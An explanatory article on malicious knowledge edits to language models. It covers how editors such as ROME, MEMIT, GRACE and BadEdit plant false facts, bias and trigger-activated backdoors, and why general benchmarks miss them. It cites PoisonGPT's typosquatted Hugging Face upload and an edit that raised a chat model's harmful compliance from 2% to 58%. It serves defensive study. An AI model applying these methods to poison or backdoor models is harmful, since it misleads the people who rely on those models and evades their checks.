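# Malicious knowledge edits in language models: false facts, backdoors and how to detect them

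## What is a knowledge edit, and where is it stored?

A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a trained language model that makes it give a new answer about a chosen subject while leaving its other answers unchanged. A language model continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Some of the stored facts are wrong from the start or go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a few of them is expensive. Researchers have therefore built editors, methods that change one fact or a few thousand by altering a small part of the parameters or adding a small set of new ones.

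The same editors can insert falsehoods, because their arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the new answer is true. A malicious edit plants a false claim, a bias or a harmful behaviour in a model without the knowledge of the people who will use it. Anyone able to alter the model can make one. How easy the edit is to find later depends partly on where it is stored. Some editors change dense weights, the ordinary matrices that a model uses for every input. Others write to a numbered table entry that most inputs never use. Defenders can count and inspect these separate entries, but attackers can use them to store edits that ordinary use would rarely trigger.

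### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

Nearly all large language models are transformers: stacks of layers that pass a vector, the hidden state, upwards for each token of the input. Every layer adds to this vector twice. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position by itself. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Each consists of two matrices, K and V, with a simple non-linear function f between them:

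FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposes reading this formula as a lookup. Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The dot product of the hidden state x and a key is a number that is large when the input matches the key's pattern, and f turns negative numbers into zero. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its key's number.

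The study tested what the keys respond to by sampling 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer and collecting the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing found at least one pattern for every sampled key, such as text ending in the word "substitutes" for a key in the lowest layer, or text about television shows for a key in the highest. But a single memory rarely determines a layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. An inspector can therefore read the patterns but can't point to a single row that holds a given fact.

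Knowledge-editing methods use a coarser version of this interpretation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix alone, W, as the store. The key is the whole vector k that enters W, and the value is the vector W k that comes out. A fact then corresponds to a pair of vectors rather than to particular neurons.

They chose the layer to edit using causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts in three conditions: normally, with noise added to the subject's name so that the answer usually failed, and with the same noise but one internal state restored to its clean value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that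 token, restoring feed-forward layers recovered much more than restoring attention (a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6). Causal tracing shows where in the model recall takes place, but not whether a new fact can be written there, which they tested with their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

### The ROME update

Editing research represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit request keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example with Paris. A successful edit must do more than change the answer to one exact prompt. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, illustrate the requirements with an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The edited model should answer "baseball" to the original prompt (efficacy) and to rephrased versions of it (generalisation).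 It should still give the right sport for Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson (specificity), and it should not start repeating the word "baseball".

ROME meets such a request by computing one key and one value and then forcing W to connect them. For the key, the editor feeds the model short random texts that end in the subject's name and averages the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. For the value, it searches by gradient descent for an output vector that makes the model predict the new object, with a penalty if the model's idea of what kind of thing the subject is begins to drift. Up to this point no parameter has changed. The last step adds a matrix to W, which Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, write as

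ΔW = r kᵀ C⁻¹ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

In this formula, k is the subject's key, a column vector, and kᵀ is the same vector written as a row. The residual r = v* − W k is the difference between the wanted value v* and the value W gives now. The matrix C records which directions ordinary keys occupy, and how strongly. The editor estimates it once by summing k kᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited matrix maps k exactly to v*. Of all the changes that achieve this, this one alters the outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by squared error. The change has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

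A two-dimensional case shows the mechanics. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key at first returns itself as its value. The subject's key is (1, 0) and the wanted value is (0, 2). The residual is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), the denominator is 1, and the change is

ΔW = [[−1, 0], [2, 0]]

which turns W into [[0, 0], [2, 1]]. The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 2), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it has nothing in common with the edited key. The mixed key (0.6, 0.8) used to return (0.6, 0.8) and now returns (0, 2). It overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 times the residual, and with these numbers that happens to carry it all the way to the planted value. In general any other key q moves by r multiplied by kᵀ C⁻¹ q / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k). An edit to dense weights therefore has no edge. Its effect fades as keys become less alike, and a related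 subject can pick up part of it.

The matrix C determines which other keys keep their outputs after the edit. Suppose the two coordinates of a key tend to rise together in ordinary text, so that C is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The change then becomes r times the row (1, −0.5). The key (0.5, 1), which fits the usual pattern, still returns (0.5, 1), but (0, 1), which the edit left unchanged before, now returns (0.5, 0). ROME limits the disturbance only on average, across the keys in its sample of text.

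MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves one such least-squares problem for a batch of facts and spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues measured an efficacy of 96.7%, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Running ROME 10,000 times in a row resulted in an efficacy of 21.0% and an accuracy on unrelated facts of 0.9%.

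AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the change by a projection matrix that removes every component along directions carrying preserved knowledge. In the example above, protecting (0, 1) does not hinder the edit. Protecting (0.6, 0.8) as well would leave no direction in which to write, since two independent keys fill a two-dimensional space. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and so more room, but the protection is still approximate because it covers a sample of 100,000 facts and treats a direction as free if those facts hardly use it. Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 successive edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, efficacy was 98.9% with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

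### Memory layers with learned keys

Some newer models contain a store designed for lookup. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced up to three feed-forward layers of a transformer with memory layers that share one large pool of keys and values. A memory layer computes a query vector from the hidden state, scores it against the keys, and keeps a fixed number of the best matches (for example, 32). It then converts their scores into weights that sum to one and returns the weighted sum of the corresponding values. The other values contribute nothing for that token. The largest pool had 64 million keys and 128 billion parameters.

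Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow, so the layer uses a shortcut from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). It stores two short lists of half-keys and forms each full key by combining one entry from each list. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys can therefore address 1,048,576 slots, while the search only has to go through the two lists. This matters to anyone inspecting slots one at a time, because each half-key helps address 1,024 slots, even though every slot has its own value.

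Sparse memory finetuning updates a model through these layers. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) count how often the model reads each slot while processing a batch of new text, and compare that with how many of 1,000 batches of general text also make it read that slot. Slots score highest if the model reads them often for the new text but seldom for general text. Training then changes the values of only the top-scoring slots and leaves the backbone (all the parameters outside the memory module) unchanged. They taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, changing at most 500 of about a million slots at each step. The model's score on a separate question set fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary finetuning of all parameters and 71% with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices.

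A budget of 500 slots per step is far smaller than a weight matrix, but far larger than one slot per fact. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models, so developers don't need to plan for them from the start.

### N-gram tables: Engram and Per-Layer Embedding

A memory layer picks its slots by comparing vectors. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a module developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek that instead picks slots from the literal text. It looks up n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens.

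The lookup first merges tokens that differ only in form, such as a word with and without a capital letter. At each position, the module then takes the n-grams that end there. If each word is one token, the n-grams at the end of "the Space Needle" are the 2-gram "Space Needle" and the 3-gram "the Space Needle". Several hash functions, which are fixed formulas, each turn an n-gram into a row number in a separate table. The module joins the rows into one long vector e. Many n-grams share each row because the possible n-grams far outnumber the rows, but two n-grams that share a row in one table will seldom do so in all of them.

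Next comes the gate. The rows are the same wherever the phrase occurs, so the module has to judge whether they suit the context. One learned matrix, W_K, turns e into a key, and another, W_V, turns it into a value. The gate compares the key with the current hidden state h:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, the dot is the inner product, d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. When the retrieved content conflicts with the context, α approaches 0 and little of that content is let through.

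To inject the value, the module multiplies it by α, passes the result through a short convolution that mixes in gated values from a few earlier positions, and adds the output to the hidden state. Attention and the rest of the layer then run as usual. In DeepSeek's design, the hidden state runs in four parallel branches, which share one table and one W_V. Each branch has its own W_K and therefore its own gate.

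Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese Qwen team, has a similar module called Per-Layer Embedding. It uses the same sequence of hashing, gating and adding, also with four gates, but in a single layer. LMSYS (2026) gives its size as 51 billion parameters, in addition to the main model's 125 billion. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that in the team's own tests, spreading the same number of parameters over several layers brought no consistent benefit. The team put the module in the second layer so that the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the first layer is still running, which is possible because the row numbers depend only on the input tokens.

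The tables are very large, but the model reads only a few rows for each token. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 768,022,850 rows in two layers, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 320,001,536 in one. DeepSeek's model uses 24 hash functions per layer, so it reads 48 rows per token. Qwen's uses 16 in its single layer, so it reads 16.

Setting all of these rows to zero gives a rough estimate of how much of a model's factual knowledge they hold. *Let the Gate Decide* reports that DeepSeek's model then lost about 70% of its accuracy on PopQA, a test of factual recall, and Qwen's lost about a third. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* and found smaller losses, roughly half for DeepSeek's model and a quarter for Qwen's, while DeepSeek's score on school mathematics hardly changed (96.4 to 95.8). The exact share evidently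 depends on the details of the test. In both cases the backbone still answers many factual questions without its tables, so an edit that writes only to the rows may have to outweigh an older answer stored elsewhere.

Two features of this design complicate the idea that each fact has its own slot. First, rows are selected by wording rather than meaning. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rephrased question can therefore read unedited rows, and unrelated sentences can read edited ones. Second, every lookup passes through the fusion parameters (W_K, W_V, the convolution and whatever else transforms, gates and adds the retrieved rows), which are no more divisible into separate items than an ordinary weight matrix. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats the rows and fusion parameters as one memory subsystem and shows that this subsystem can carry a backdoor.

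### Codebooks with a radius

GRACE, an editor introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), leaves all the original weights unchanged. It wraps one layer of a trained model and adds a codebook, a list of entries that each have a key, a value and a radius. When the model makes a mistake, GRACE stores the hidden state entering that layer as a new key. It then runs 100 steps of gradient descent to find a value that produces the wanted answer when it replaces the layer's output.

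From then on, GRACE measures the distance from each incoming hidden state to the nearest key. If the state is within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer computes its output from its own weights. In text-generating models, the replacement happens only at the last token of the prompt.

In the two-dimensional example, an entry with key (1, 0) and value (0, 2) behaves quite differently from the ROME change. The mixed key (0.6, 0.8) is about 0.89 away from the entry's key. With a radius of 0.5, the edit has no effect on the mixed key, while with a radius of 0.9, the stored value replaces the original output entirely. A larger radius therefore covers more rephrasings of the edited question, but also more unrelated questions.

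GRACE adjusts the radii as edits accumulate. If a new correction falls near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE expands the old entry's radius to cover it. If the answer is different, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. There can therefore be fewer entries than edits. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 corrections to a question-answering model needed 137 keys. Another 1,392 corrections, to invented sentences in biographies, needed 1,341 keys because almost every correction had its own text.

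### Backdoors, and who can write to a model

A false fact appears whenever someone asks about the subject. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a topic. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans. An attacker who has put a backdoor into the model includes certain words in an application and is always approved, while other applicants notice nothing.

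The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate can mislead on its own because the answer the attacker wants is sometimes correct, as when a loan applicant qualifies anyway. Fogel and colleagues therefore test their small model only on inputs whose correct answer differs from the attacker's, and run each input again without the trigger. To work and stay hidden, a backdoor needs a high rate with the trigger and a rate near zero without it.

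An attacker needs to be able to change the model's weights, and the most accessible route is republishing. Platforms such as Hugging Face let anyone download an open-weight model, alter it and upload the result, possibly under a name close to the original's. Youssef and colleagues note that nobody on these platforms checks whether the uploaded weights came from the training the uploader describes. Code for the main editing methods is public, and putting ten facts into a 7-billion-parameter model with MEMIT takes under three minutes.

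An insider at the developer, or at a company that hosts the model, can make the same change in the same way before release, which is worse for the victim. Someone who suspects a republished model can get a clean copy, meaning a trusted version from before the suspected edit, from the original publisher. But if an insider acted early enough, the publisher's own file already contains the edit and can't serve as a clean copy.

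Someone who controls an update pipeline may not need to edit the weights directly. GRACE turns a stream of inputs and corrected answers into codebook entries, so whoever supplies the corrections decides what the model will say. If a developer ships a memory table separately from the rest of the model, an attacker could also swap the table without changing the backbone's files. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, however, stores its table and fusion parameters in the same checkpoint files as the rest of the model, so tampering with them changes those files.

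## How does an edit plant a false fact?

An attacker plants a false fact the same way a developer would correct one, but gives the editing method a wrong answer to store. Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security demonstrated this publicly in *PoisonGPT* in July 2023. They used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in the real group's name.

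The only benchmark used was ToxiGen, which tests how a model handles hateful language. The edited model's accuracy on it differed from the original's by 0.1%, but ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of history or any other factual subject. The evidence that other facts survived the edit was one correct answer to another question and the published results for ROME.

The upload showed that an edited model could be distributed through Hugging Face, but not that it harmed anyone. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Its page included a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI, but no mention of the planted falsehood. Huynh told Vice that most downloaders probably knew what they were getting and that the consequences were minor. Huynh's company was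 also advertising its own product for certifying where models come from. The case for taking malicious edits seriously now rests on later, larger experiments.

### Which falsehoods take hold

Medicine was an early test because a wrong dose can injure someone. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited 1,025 false biomedical statements into GPT-J, using a rank-one change to a single feed-forward layer that touched about 1.1% of the weights. The edits made the false completion more likely and the true one less likely, for rephrased prompts as well as the original ones. They also wrote 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the United States medical licensing exam and edited them into Llama 3 8B. The edited model answered 36.0% of the exam questions differently from the original model. This figure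 counts any change of answer, so the model may have adopted the planted claim less often.

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of planting a falsehood in five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Alpaca, Vicuna and two versions of Mistral. The first was ROME, and the second was fine-tuning, restricted to one layer and stopped early. The third was in-context editing, which leaves the weights alone and states the falsehood in the prompt. An attacker would need to control the prompt every time someone used the model, so in-context editing is more useful here as a comparison than as an example of a malicious edit.

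They sorted the falsehoods by how familiar the subject is. "Vaccines contain microchips" counts as common-sense misinformation because most models can answer a question about the contents of vaccines. "Osteoblasts impede myelination" counts as long-tail misinformation because it uses specialist terms that models rarely encounter. For each falsehood, they asked the plain question, a rephrased version, and a version that tests an implication of the edit, typically by using another name for the subject ("immunizations" instead of "vaccines"). The percentages below are averages of their results for the five models.

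| Method | Falsehood | Plain question | Rephrased | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | common-sense | 73.6 | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| ROME | long-tail | 65.2 | 47.6 | 15.6 |
| One-layer fine-tuning | common-sense | 60.2 | 44.6 | 48.6 |
| One-layer fine-tuning | long-tail | 50.6 | 36.6 | 31.6 |
| In-context | common-sense | 92.2 | 76.8 | 84.8 |
| In-context | long-tail | 88.6 | 82.8 | 53.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common-sense misinformation is easier to plant than long-tail misinformation. With ROME, though, the gap on plain questions is modest, and in Alpaca and Vicuna the long-tail falsehoods were planted more often than the common-sense ones. The gap is large in the last column. A planted claim about osteoblasts rarely reappeared when the model was asked about it in another way, perhaps because the model had never learned that the two wordings concern the same thing. Results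 also depend heavily on the model. ROME planted the common-sense falsehoods 90% of the time in Llama 3 and 45% of the time in Alpaca.

Even these scores may overstate how well the editing methods work. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual tests in editing research with an evaluation closer to real use, applying each edit separately to a fresh copy of a 7-billion-parameter chat model. On a set of ordinary questions, ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% in the usual tests to 58.5% in the more realistic evaluation, and on rephrased questions it fell from 74.4% to 41.1%. A fine-tuning method fell by a similar amount, from 100% to 61.1% and from 96.6% to 56.0%. Someone who plants a single fact can keep trying until it works, so a success rate near 60% is not much of an obstacle. Failures on rephrased questions are a bigger problem for the attacker, who can't control how other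 people word their questions.

### One biased sentence

The same experiments tested whether edits could plant prejudice. Chen and colleagues used edits such as "Poor performer in math is female", then described a girl and a boy joining a class and asked for the gender of the one who is poor at maths, which the description leaves unclear. With ROME, the share of Llama 3's answers that matched the planted bias rose from 44% to 92% for gender and from 14.8% to 100% for race. The test sets were small, with about 25 questions for gender and 27 for race, judging by the steps of 4 and 3.7 points between possible scores.

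They then tested whether editing one biased sentence into Llama 3 also made its answers about other groups more biased. They measured how often the model gave a biased answer in each of five categories and averaged the results over five such sentences. After a ROME edit about gender, biased answers rose from 63.8% to 86.4% on gender, from 29.6% to 51.1% on race, from 68.0% to 76.0% on religion and from 59.9% to 76.0% on sexual orientation. The rate for disability barely changed. Fine-tuning had similar effects, and a fine-tuned edit about race raised biased answers on race to 85.2%. Stating the biased sentence in the prompt barely changed the rate in any category, so the spread seems to come from changing the weights.

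It is less clear whether the edits spread hostility to particular groups or a general habit of guessing. The score treats "unknown" as unbiased and any named person or group as biased. Each edit replaced "unknown" with a specific answer, so it may have taught the model to guess on questions of this form, whoever they were about. A model that guesses like this is still unfit to screen job applicants, but it is not necessarily more hostile to a particular group than before. Testing an edit that replaces "unknown" with a harmless guess would help to separate the two explanations.

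Edits can also weaken a model's refusals. In the medical study, Han and colleagues changed one feed-forward layer of Llama 3's chat version and raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with on a standard test from 2% to 58%.

### What general benchmarks miss

An attacker wants the model to seem normal in every other respect. Chen and colleagues checked this on Llama 3 with yes-or-no questions and tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and drawing inferences from a sentence. After one ROME edit that planted misinformation, the yes-or-no score went from 62.4% to 61.1% and general knowledge from 35.8% to 35.2%. The other two scores changed by less than a tenth of a point. Edits that corrected a genuine mistake left scores in the same range, so these tests can't be used to distinguish a malicious edit from a well-meant one.

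*EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark published in May 2026 (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gives similar figures. It groups the harms into misinformation (5,936 items), bias (127) and safety violations (800), which are answers that break the model's own rules on harmful behaviour. After five successive ROME edits that planted misinformation in Llama 3, none of the four general scores fell by more than 1.3 points. The bias figures for that model match those of Chen and colleagues to two decimal places, so they add no independent evidence, but the misinformation and safety figures are new.

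An edit may do a good deal of damage close to the edited fact even when general benchmark scores hardly move. Mao and colleagues also report locality, their name for specificity. For Llama 3 it was 41.7% after ROME and 36.8% after MEMIT, so more than half of the answers that should have stayed the same had changed, while the general benchmark scores barely moved. WISE, an editor that keeps new facts in a separate memory and uses it when a question seems related, scored 100% on locality and planted its falsehoods every time. In the bias experiments, a fairness test run on Llama 3 before and after the edit would have shown the race score jump by more than 20 points. "Stealthy" in this literature mostly means that an edit barely changes a few broad averages, so a test aimed at the right subject could still detect it.

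### From a planted fact to its consequences

An edited model may say that the Space Needle is in Paris and still quote the ticket price in dollars, whereas a person who believed the false location would expect to pay in euros. Researchers test for this inconsistency with multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine two or more facts, at least one of which the editor has changed.

Mao and colleagues tested models on 3,000 such questions with invented facts, each needing two to four steps. After editing with ROME, Llama 3 recalled the planted facts 100% of the time. It answered 59.4% of the intermediate single-step questions correctly and reached the final answer in 21.0% of cases, up from 15.6% before the edit. These figures are generous, because a question counted as solved if the model answered any one of its several wordings correctly. Mistral and Qwen2.5 had similar final-answer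 rates, at 24.3% and 18.3%. WISE did better on Llama 3, at 47.9%, but the model still missed the final answer to more than half of the questions.

An edit with low scores of this kind can still do harm. When the model fails to carry the planted fact through a chain of reasoning, it may give the true answer, or it may give a third answer that is wrong in a way the attacker never intended. But the scores do show that an attacker has poor control over what the model concludes from a planted fact.

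ROME on Llama 3 scored higher, at 45.6%, on a second set of questions based on real changes in the world rather than invented ones. Mao and colleagues infer that models take in a falsehood more readily if it resembles a normal update. Part of the gap may arise because about three quarters of the real-world questions needed only two steps, compared with 38% of those based on invented changes.

They also report that stronger models are more vulnerable. With one method, DeepSeek-R1 reached 70.1% on the multi-step questions and GPT-4 reached 69.5%. In those tests the experimenters supplied the false facts in the prompt and did not change the weights. A capable model that is told to accept a premise should reason from it correctly, so the result mostly reflects good instruction-following. Performance dropped as the number of false facts grew, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.1% to 46.0% when all 3,000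 were supplied at once.

### Spread between agents

Developers increasingly use several models as agents that exchange messages and divide up a task. If one agent carries a planted falsehood, the others may adopt it. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, set up a chat room in which five agents discussed a fact for three rounds. The attacker controlled one agent's weights but not its instructions. The attacker first trained this agent to support its answers with detailed evidence, then used ROME to plant the falsehood.

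After three rounds, the unedited agents gave the planted answer 42% of the time with Vicuna, 38% with Llama 3 and 51% with Gemma. Without the training in persuasion, the figures were 23%, 36% and 47%, so the edit alone was nearly as effective for Llama 3 and Gemma. Offensive falsehoods spread less, at roughly 10% to 18%. Larger groups were also more resistant, with the rate falling from 42% to 29% when there were ten Vicuna agents instead of five. The unedited agents also influenced the edited one. The edited Vicuna agent gave the planted answer 98.6% of the time when questioned alone, but only 62.7% of the time in the group.

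The falsehood could outlast the conversation because some systems store past chats and search them for relevant passages to answer new questions. When unedited agents later answered questions using such an archive, they gave the planted answer in 27% to 51% of cases, depending on the model and the number of passages retrieved.

The setup favoured the attacker, because the platform told every agent to discuss the false fact. The models also readily accepted claims in their prompts, even without an edit. Unedited Llama 3 gave the planted answer 1.4% of the time when asked directly, and 75.7% of the time when the prompt asserted it. The experiment mainly measured how readily these models accept claims they are given, with an edited agent as the source.

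A later test by some of the same researchers found much less damage. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a programming team with a manager, three coders and an agent that ran the finished code. They edited a false programming fact into one coder, for instance that Python removes duplicates using a function called "distinct()". When they made the edits with ROME, the team's success rate fell from 30.7% to 29.9% with Llama 3.1 and from 71.5% to 71.0% with Qwen2.5.

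They attribute this to self-repair, since the teams wrote code that avoided the false fact. That is partly plausible, because a program can usually remove duplicates in several ways, while a quiz question has one answer. But about 62% of the Qwen team's programs already avoided the relevant piece of knowledge before the edit, and the share rose only to 65% afterwards, so in most cases the falsehood never came up. Planting ten false facts in the same coder did more harm. Llama teams then produced a code file in only 62% of attempts, compared with 99% after a single edit.

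Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a simpler explanation for why groups often remain accurate. They gave some agents misleading passages to read instead of editing any weights. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. When one agent in three had read such a passage, the two well-informed agents outvoted it, and debate did no better than a majority vote among agents that had read the same material but never communicated. If edited agents behave like misinformed ones, a group protects its users as long as most of its members run on different, clean models, but five copies of one edited model would offer no such protection.

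### The case that editing is a serious risk

Youssef and colleagues use findings like these to argue that editing is attractive to attackers because it is accessible, affordable, effective and stealthy. Free software libraries include worked examples that someone with little programming experience can adapt. ROME needs one example per fact, while they estimate that LoRA needs hundreds and full fine-tuning thousands. The edited model is no larger or slower than the original. They add that victims are unlikely to suspect tampering, because they will attribute any false answers they notice to the ordinary unreliability of language models.

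The later experiments don't weaken the points about access and cost, but the claim of effectiveness needs more qualification. Youssef and colleagues cite a score of 88.1% for ROME on rephrased questions, measured on GPT-2 XL with a standard editing test. On the newer models that Chen and colleagues used, the average was below 50%, and most planted facts had little influence on multi-step reasoning. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. Getting a chatbot to recommend a particular drug requires changing only one answer to one common question. A single edit will do little for an attacker who wants to change how a model reasons about a whole subject.

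Youssef and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that editing can wreck a model. They reply that later versions of ROME avoid the collapses that some single edits used to cause. The second is that most people use proprietary models, which outsiders can't edit. They reply that insiders could still edit those models, and that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves. The journalists' readers and the organisations' customers are exposed too, often without knowing that a language model was involved. The third is that unedited models already produce bias and misinformation, so editing adds nothing new. They reply that many checks look for systematic patterns, which a single targeted falsehood may not show. This reply is strongest for isolated facts and doesn't fit the biased edits to Llama 3, which left a pattern across several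 categories.

Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune them, which raises the question of whether editing works better. Several of the comparisons that favour editing used a weak form of fine-tuning. Han and colleagues found that a rank-one edit beat fine-tuning on every measure when planting medical falsehoods, but they fine-tuned only one layer. In their chat-room experiment, Ju and colleagues compared editing with 25 training steps on one layer, after which the trained Vicuna agent itself gave the planted answer in only 12% of cases.

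Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Believe It or Not*, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They planted 24 false claims, ranging from minor news events to a wrong law of gravity, with AlphaEdit and with synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on many varied generated texts that treat the claim as true. They then tested whether the model acted on the claim. For example, they asked a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F to write software for a smart oven. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests and abandoned the planted facts when challenged. After document training, the model usually applied the false claim, defended it through four rounds of argument with another model, and kept to it when told that its training had contained something false. Only claims that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. The model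 trained on the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

The comparison is not quite even, because Slocum and colleagues wanted to plant detailed stories and had to cut them into single sentences for AlphaEdit. Still, it suggests that an attacker who wants a falsehood to shape a model's behaviour would do better to train than to edit. Training takes computing time and 40,000 generated documents for each claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Without precautions, the trained model also tends to mention the planted claim when answering unrelated questions, which would reveal the attack.

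An attacker can combine fine-tuning with editing. Youssef and colleagues describe someone who fine-tunes a model to summarise news well, then slips in a few edits before publishing it. Users have a real reason to download the model, and the fine-tuning explains why its weights differ from the original's.

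## How does an edit install a backdoor?

A method that can insert a false fact into a model can also install a backdoor, using almost the same arithmetic. The edit links a trigger to a behaviour instead of a subject to a property. The trigger takes the place of the subject's name, and the output the attacker wants takes the place of the new object. For example, a method that makes the model continue "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" can also make it label any film review containing the trigger "negative".

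### The trigger as a key

ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, but an attacker writing a backdoor takes the key from the trigger's position instead. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to treat backdoors as a knowledge-editing problem in this way.

They also point out a difference from ordinary facts. A subject's name stands for the same thing in every sentence, but a trigger has to work inside any text. By the time the trigger's hidden state reaches the edited layer, attention has mixed in the surrounding words, so its key varies from one input to the next. BadEdit therefore takes a separate key and value from each of several example texts and solves for a change that fits them all. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of R are the differences between the wanted and current values, the change is

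ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT uses the same formula for a batch of facts. BadEdit adds a second term of the same form for clean versions of the example texts, paired with their correct answers. This term protects the model's normal performance on the task.

This approach needs few examples because the attacker specifies where the key is. Fine-tuning needs many examples for the model to learn that only the trigger predicts the output, while an edit needs just enough to cover the variation in the surrounding words.

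BadEdit changes few parameters because it rewrites one feed-forward matrix in each of a few layers. It altered 31 million of GPT-2 XL's 1.5 billion parameters (about 2%) and 200 million of GPT-J's 6 billion (about 3%). These parameters don't change independently, because each key adds at most one to the rank of a matrix's change. 15 triggered texts and their clean versions therefore produce a change of rank 30 or less, whereas the maximum possible rank in GPT-2 XL is 1,600.

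Clean inputs are mostly unaffected because a rare trigger's key points partly in a direction that ordinary keys seldom do. Suppose ordinary keys lie almost entirely along the first of two coordinates, so that C is [[1, 0], [0, 0.01]], and the trigger's key is (0.6, 0.8). ROME's formula then changes the weights by r times the row (0.009, 1.243). This adds the whole residual r to the output for the trigger's key, but less than 1% of it to the output for the ordinary key (1, 0). If C were the identity matrix, the edit would add 60% of r to the ordinary key's output.

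A common word does not have such a direction to itself. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, common-word triggers succeeded 86% to 92% of the time, compared with at least 94% for rarer words and phrases.

### Near-perfect success on simple tasks

Li and colleagues tested BadEdit on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news by topic, naming a person's mother tongue and giving an opinion. The trigger was meant to make the model answer "negative", "sports" and "Hungarian" in the first three tasks, respectively, and express dislike in the fourth. Each backdoor used 15 examples and took about two minutes to install in GPT-2 XL and about six in GPT-J. The attack success rate was 100% for reviews, at least 99.8% for news and mother tongues, and 96% to 97% for opinions.

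Accuracy on clean inputs changed by about one point at most. Some of these comparisons are weak evidence, because GPT-2 XL classified only 57.8% of the film reviews correctly before the edit, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The few-shot results, where the prompt includes labelled examples, are more convincing. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on reviews went from 86.12% to 86.08%, and GPT-J's from 92.66% to 92.55%.

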